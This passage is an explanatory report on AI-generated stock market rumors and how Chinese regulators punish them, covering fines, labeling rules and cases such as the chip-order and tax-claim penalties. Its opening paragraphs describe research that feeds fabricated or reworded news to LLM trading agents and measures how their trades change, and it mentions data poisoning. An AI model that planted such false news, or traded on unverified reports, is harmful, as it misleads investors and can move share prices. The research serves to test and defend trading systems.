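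Changing a decision because of false news also may not cost the investor much. In a two-month simulation with 10,000 dollars of the investor's own money, a single false item left the account better off by an average of 30 dollars if the news was good and 125 dollars if it was bad. Repeated bad news cost an average of 309 dollars. Repeated good news gained an average of 1,309 dollars, mostly because one share rose sharply. The simulation replayed historical prices, so the agents' orders could not move the market.

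The greater danger may be that many trading agents react to the same report at once. Each false item in the repeated campaigns led the agent to place about $16,000 in trades. If 10,000 similar accounts did the same, their orders would total $160 million, enough to move a small company's share price. Nobody has yet shown this happening in a real market.

Other experiments had mixed results. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) tested subtler changes in the tone and emphasis of financial text, and succeeded in 26.67 percent of attempts on Bitcoin data, according to Wang and Saxena. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed one month of US share prices. An agent that chose its own steps earned 11.59 percent with real news and 5.26 percent with coordinated fake news. A second agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps earned 5.83 percent with the fake news. It kept most of its money out of the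 market and spread the rest more widely, so its largest loss from a peak was 0.99 percent, compared with 4.92 percent for the first agent. Yan and colleagues regard the fixed sequence as a partial safeguard, but their table has no result for the second agent with real news, so it is unclear how much the fake news reduced its earnings.

Designers of trading systems can also limit the influence of repeated reports. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) describes a system that combines related news reports into one summary before judging their tone. Thirteen versions of an earthquake story would then count as one, though the system could still act on it if it were false.

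In a March 2025 report on capital markets, the International Organization of Securities Commissions listed malicious uses of AI among the main concerns, along with dependence on a small number of outside technology providers, which could make agents at different firms react alike. Reuters' *China to crack down on stock market fake news* reported that an official Chinese newspaper described AI the same month as a new tool for misleading investors and manipulating shares.

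When an investor asks a chatbot whether a rumor is true, the chatbot may search the web, find a dozen rewritten copies of one false article, and treat them as independent confirmation. The investor can still look for a company statement before selling, but an AI agent with permission to trade may sell before anyone checks.

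## How Chinese regulators punish AI-generated rumors

Three national bodies deal with false reports about Chinese companies and markets. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes the rules for online content and has platforms delete posts and close accounts. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) fines people who disrupt the stock and futures markets and can ban them from the industry. The police, under the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), investigate crimes and can also fine people or detain them for several days without a trial.

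Most of the powers Chinese regulators use to punish AI-generated rumors predate chatbots. When iFlytek threatened legal action in May 2023, China's securities law already banned false information, and its internet rules covered AI-generated text.

### Rules for users, AI companies and platforms

The deep synthesis provisions, often called China's deepfake rules, took effect on 10 January 2023. They cover text as well as images, audio and video (Duan, Cai and Zou, 2023, *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). They ban both users and providers from using deep synthesis technology to make or spread fake news. iFlytek probably had this ban in mind when it called generating falsehoods with a language model illegal, though it is less clear that an anonymous risk warning counts as news.

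The provisions also require AI providers to verify their users' identities and keep logs. If someone typed the iFlytek prompt into a genuine Chinese chatbot, its operator should have been able to trace the account.

The generative AI measures came into force on 15 August 2023, twelve weeks after iFlytek's fall. In May they were still a draft, which would have required AI output to be "truthful and accurate" and given providers three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. Duan and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, objected that language models sometimes produce confident nonsense and that users can get around a provider's safeguards. Under the final version, providers need only take effective steps to make their output more accurate and reliable, and they have no deadline for retraining. They are still responsible for the output as its producers.

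The labeling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible notice on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it.

| Rules | Users | AI providers | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis provisions, January 2023 | Must not make or spread fake news with AI, or remove labels | Verify identities, keep logs, label content that could mislead | App stores must check that AI apps have met safety requirements |
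| Generative AI measures, August 2023 | Must not generate illegal content | Answer for output, stop illegal content, restrict users who break the law | No separate duties for sites that only host posts |
| Labeling measures, September 2025 | Declare AI content when posting it | Add visible and hidden labels | Check for hidden labels and mark AI or suspected AI content |

The labels work better for pictures and videos than for a text like the one about iFlytek, which loses its metadata when someone copies it into a chat group. Removing the labels to deceive people is illegal but hard to detect. Platforms can look for signs of AI writing, but detection programs make many mistakes with short texts.

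### The Gansu train crash story

A few weeks before iFlytek's shares fell, police in the northwestern province of Gansu made one of the first detentions linked to the deep synthesis provisions. A man surnamed Hong had allegedly used ChatGPT to write a story about an invented train crash that killed nine construction workers. *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story* (Hamilton, 2023) reports that 21 accounts belonging to a media company in southern China posted the story, and that it had 15,000 views by the time officials realized it was false. Police searched Hong's home and took "criminal coercive measures" against him, which are temporary limits on a suspect's freedom.

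The police suspected Hong of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad public order offense that normally carries up to five years in prison and is not specific to AI. The new provisions had made his use of ChatGPT illegal, but he faced prison under ordinary criminal law. The provisions' requirements for AI companies did little here, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China and had no reason to collect Chinese identity documents.

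### False information and market manipulation

China's Securities Law bans anyone from making up or spreading false or misleading information that disturbs the securities market. The law separately bans market manipulation, which is deliberately distorting a price or trading volume, for example by trading between accounts one person controls or publishing false information to make others buy or sell.

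The two offenses can overlap, but manipulation is much harder to prove. He Chunyan, Gao Minghao and colleagues (2026), also lawyers at Han Kun, list what regulators examine in manipulation cases: who really controlled the accounts, whether the person acted on purpose, whether the trading was abnormal, and whether it affected the price or volume. They found 211 published penalty decisions on manipulation from 2016 to 2025, about 21 a year. In false-information cases, by contrast, the CSRC has punished people who did not trade or earn anything.

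Legal scholars still argue over cases where the manipulator mainly uses information. In a 2026 law journal article, Li Can and Jiang Aoli, who work for Shanghai prosecutors, proposed that manipulation by trading distorts prices and volumes, while manipulation by information distorts other investors' decisions.

The fine for false information depends on the gain:

- minimum fine = the gain or 200,000 yuan, whichever is larger
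- maximum fine = ten times the gain or 2 million yuan, whichever is larger

The regulator also confiscates the gain. For manipulation, He Chunyan and colleagues cite Article 192 of the law, which uses the same multiples but sets the fixed amounts five times higher, at 1 million and 10 million yuan. Serious cases of either offense can lead to prison.

If the CSRC had found whoever wrote the iFlytek article and decided that the article had disturbed the market, it could have fined that person at least 200,000 yuan, even if they had earned nothing from it. The law also makes people who spread false information liable for investors' losses. A shareholder who sold near the low on 24 May could in principle have sued, but would have had to identify the writer and show that the article caused the loss.

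### The chip-order case

The minimum fine is large for people who earn very little from a rumor, as in the case of the bloggers Feng Pengpeng and Ban Keke. On 29 August 2025, Feng published an article on the messaging app WeChat falsely claiming that a listed company had received large additional orders for chips. Ban found the article online, rewrote it with more exaggerations and published the new version, earning 173.70 yuan.

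In May 2026 the CSRC's Beijing bureau fined Ban 250,000 yuan, about 1,439 times Ban's gain. The law sets a fixed range for fines when the gain is below 200,000 yuan. If it used only multiples of the gain, Ban's fine could not have exceeded 1,737 yuan. Feng, who had earned 119.83 yuan, received the minimum fine of 200,000 yuan.

Ban argued that an AI tool had generated the text from Feng's article, and admitted not checking it carefully but denied intending to mislead the market. Ban also pointed to the tiny profit and the family's finances. The bureau rejected these arguments, according to Yicai's *“AI生成3000字股市谣言被处罚”上热搜，监管提醒AI不是“挡箭牌”* (2026). It said that the rewriting had made the claims more misleading, and that a blogger with some influence should have known they would disturb the market.

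Bai Yaohua, a lawyer, told International Finance News (republished by JRJ) that an AI tool has no legal personality, so its user is responsible for what it produces. This rule seems sensible, since otherwise anyone could escape a fine by having a chatbot rewrite a rumor. But it also means a careless user can receive much the same fine as someone who meant to deceive.

### The market crackdown since 2025

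In March 2025, official newspapers reported that the CSRC would work with the police and the internet regulator to combat AI-written market rumors. It also planned to deny false stories more quickly and teach investors to recognize them, according to Reuters.

On 19 December 2025 the CAC and the CSRC announced that they had closed or penalized a batch of online accounts. Caixin Global's *China Targets AI-Generated Misinformation, Illegal Stock Tips in New Cleanup* (2025) lists the reasons, including inventing policies, distorting company disclosures, generating false content with AI and giving illegal stock tips. Closing accounts is faster than bringing a case and cuts off the owners' income from readers, but they can open or buy new accounts.

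The CSRC handled 19 false-information cases in 2025, according to gmt8press' *CSRC* (2026), a rough English translation of the regulator's annual summary. The translation also lists 19 major manipulation cases, so one of the figures could be a mistake. Manipulation is a different offense from spreading false information. In the translation's largest example involving an online personality, a person surnamed Jin manipulated 32 shares by "scalping", which usually means buying a share, recommending it to followers and selling as they buy. The CSRC imposed a penalty of more than 83 million yuan, hundreds of times what it took from Ban.

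False information cases are a small part of the work of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). Its chairman, Wu Qing, said in June 2026 that the commission had handled 1,358 cases of all kinds in a little over two years. At that rate, 19 false information cases would be about 3 percent of a year's total.

Local police also punish market rumors. On 20 May 2026, a woman surnamed Wang in Nanchong, Sichuan province, posted an article of about 3,000 characters on the news app Toutiao. She had generated it with a language model to earn money from readers. Xinhua reported that the article included false claims about stamp duty and about replacing the T+1 trading rule with T+0. Police gave her an administrative penalty, which doesn't require a criminal trial, and the article was removed.

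The police also objected to Wang's "misleading" forecast of the stock market. Unlike a claim that a new tax exists, a forecast turns out right or wrong only after it is published. Punishing forecasts would put many honest analysts at risk. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Wang would have been penalized for the forecast without the invented policies.

### Penalties for passing on a false tax claim

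On 20 November 2026 the CSRC and the MPS published four model cases of spreading false information about the capital market, two of which involved AI. In March a group led by someone surnamed Xiang used AI to write false reports that the CSRC was suspending initial public offerings (IPOs), and posted them from more than 20 accounts. The reports were plausible because the regulator had halted IPOs before, including during the 2015 market crash. Police gave the group administrative penalties, according to Xinhua's *两部门公布4起编造传播资本市场虚假信息典型案例* (2026).

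In the two cases that did not involve AI, a person surnamed Han altered a screenshot of a news item to invent a regulatory warning about a company's head, and a person surnamed Sha made up a claim that a listed company planned to cut 30 percent of its staff.

The remaining case concerned false reports of tax increases for internet companies. One person had posted an AI-generated claim that value-added tax on online games and similar services would rise from 6 to 32 percent. CCTV's *编造传播资本市场虚假信息，罚！4起典型案例公布* (2026) reports the official statement that such rumors had visibly disturbed the shares concerned, but gives no share prices. Cailian Press's *2名证券从业人员、1名百万粉丝财经博主编造虚假信息被罚* (2026) details the penalties, which the CSRC had announced in September.

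| Person | Conduct | CSRC penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Zong Jianshu, securities professional | Invented a tax claim and posted it in a WeChat group | Five-year industry ban |
| Ma Xingrui, securities professional | Forwarded a tax claim to other WeChat groups | 300,000 yuan |
| Lu Runkai | Generated an article with an app and posted it | 200,000 yuan |
| Chen Guanghua, finance blogger | Posted the claim to more than 1.03 million followers | 200,000 yuan |

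None of the four made any money from the claims. The CSRC punished Ma and Chen, who had not invented anything, for passing on the information without checking it. As 21st Century Business Herald put it, spreading a rumor sometimes requires no malice. According to Securities Times, Lu's story spread widely only after Chen published it a day later.

The CSRC did not fine Zong because the police already had, and Chinese law does not allow two fines for the same act. The amount of the police fine is not public. If the police used the ordinary public order law, which caps fines for spreading rumors at 1,000 yuan, Zong paid far less for inventing a claim than Ma did for forwarding one, although the ban may cost Zong more in lost salary. The penalty decision dates Zong's act to 16 December 2025, but the November announcement dates it to February 2026.

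Neither the penalty reports nor the November announcement names the app that produced Lu's article or mentions a penalty for its operator, even though the 2023 measures make AI providers responsible for their output. It is also unclear whether Lu asked for a false story or believed the app's answer. If Lu believed it, the app's error was a large part of the problem, and warning users would do little to prevent similar rumors.

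### Campaigns beyond the stock market

The CAC is running a wider campaign in 2026 against the misuse of AI. Its targets include missing labels, impersonation, mass-produced low-quality content and data poisoning, which means planting false material for AI systems to learn from or retrieve. The CAC can penalize websites and the agencies that manage online accounts as well as individual users. Beijing News reports that in May, social media accounts used AI to make up a list of eight electric car makers supposedly under investigation over battery restrictions. The industry association denied the story, which could easily have moved share prices.

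The police lists also include a false accusation of using AI. In one of the 14 cases of rumors about businesses that the MPS published in August 2026, a man in the eastern city of Yangzhou claimed that a car company's real video of a drifting maneuver was AI-generated. He also invented an accident involving a self-driving vehicle. Most people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026).

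On 24 November the MPS published ten more cases, all involving AI. Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes six of them, and none was about a listed company's shares. Police took criminal measures against the maker of a fake video of a collapsing glass bridge and against a man who posed as a police officer. A false report about the seizure of smuggled rare earths worth 4.6 billion yuan was more relevant to financial markets, but it led only to an administrative penalty.

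### The promised guidance on AI

In a speech in Shanghai on 17 June 2026, Wu Qing promised that the CSRC would issue guidance on AI in capital markets "in due course". According to the full text in Securities Times, the guidance would aim to make AI safer and more reliable in investment research and customer service. Wu also promised strict action against people who used AI for illegal stock tips, rumors or illegal trading.

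In an October speech, CSRC vice-chairman Liu Haoling called for assessing AI systems before use, monitoring them afterwards and preparing for emergencies, according to National Business Daily. He also wanted regulators to define how much risk to accept in each use. In a speech on 14 November, Wu was still calling for faster research into who should be liable when AI causes harm, TMTPost reported. By then the regulator had settled the question of liability for users like Ban and Lu, but apparently not for AI companies.

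### Deterrence and its critics

Supporters of the crackdown argue that heavy penalties discourage people from abusing how quickly markets react to information, as Zheng Dengjin of the Central University of Finance and Economics told Securities Times after the September fines. Experts quoted in *Strict curbs on misleading info to guard investors* (Shi, 2026) expected stricter enforcement to attract more long-term investment. Regulators punish companies as well as members of the public, and the experts' main example was a 13 million yuan fine on Shuangliang Eco-Energy for misleading statements that exploited excitement about commercial spaceflight.

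The fines are large enough that even a small chance of one should deter people who write for small sums. Someone who expects to earn 173.70 yuan from a false article would lose money on average if the chance of a 200,000 yuan fine were above roughly 1 in 1,150. The real chance for any one article may be lower, because AI lets people publish thousands of articles and the CSRC handles a few dozen cases a year at most. Many writers also don't know that such a fine exists.

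Tian Lihui, a professor at Nankai University, told Yicai that rumors are still easy to make and exhausting to refute. He wants platforms to share liability when their algorithms recommend a false story, and companies to be able to request a temporary trading halt when a serious rumor spreads. A halt might have helped iFlytek's shareholders on 24 May by giving them time to read the company's reply before selling. But a halt would also stop people from selling when a rumor is true, and a company might request one for that reason.

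Human rights and press freedom groups argue that China's rumor offenses are so broad that officials and companies can use them against accurate criticism. In 2018 police from Inner Mongolia held a doctor, Tan Qindong, for about three months after he wrote that a popular medicinal liquor was dangerous for some older people. The manufacturer had complained that his article hurt its sales. Prosecutors eventually found the evidence insufficient and sent the case back to the police.

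Financial journalists have faced the same risk. In 2015 police detained Wang Xiaolu of the magazine *Caijing*, who had reported that the CSRC was studying how state funds might stop supporting share prices. The CSRC denied the report, and state television showed Wang confessing that he had relied on private inquiries and his own judgment. The Committee to Protect Journalists and other groups condemned his treatment. Outsiders could not check the story because it was about the same regulator that denied it. Some of the 2026 cases present the same problem, although nobody has produced evidence that the reports of an IPO suspension were true.

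Officials usually answer that the internet is not beyond the law and that they punish falsehoods, not criticism. China's highest court went further in January 2020, when it published a commentary arguing that the authorities should tolerate information that is basically true, spread without malice and not seriously harmful. Police in Wuhan had earlier reprimanded people, including the doctor Li Wenliang, for warning about what turned out to be COVID-19. The court's standard is reasonable, but people can't easily rely on it when the police or the regulator decide what is true before any court hears the case, so an investor with real evidence of a privacy problem at iFlytek might well have kept quiet.

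The published enforcement figures cannot show whether rumors have declined. A rise in cases could mean more rumors or stricter enforcement, and the CSRC and MPS announcements give the number of cases and penalties but no estimate of how many false stories circulated. Researchers could get a better idea by counting how often listed companies publish formal denials each year, or by checking a random sample of posts about companies before and after a rule change. The Dongpeng video spread in June 2026, more than a year after the crackdown began. Police detained a suspect within about a week, much faster than the nearly three years it took to punish the person who wrote the soda ash articles, but too late to help investors who had sold during the fall.
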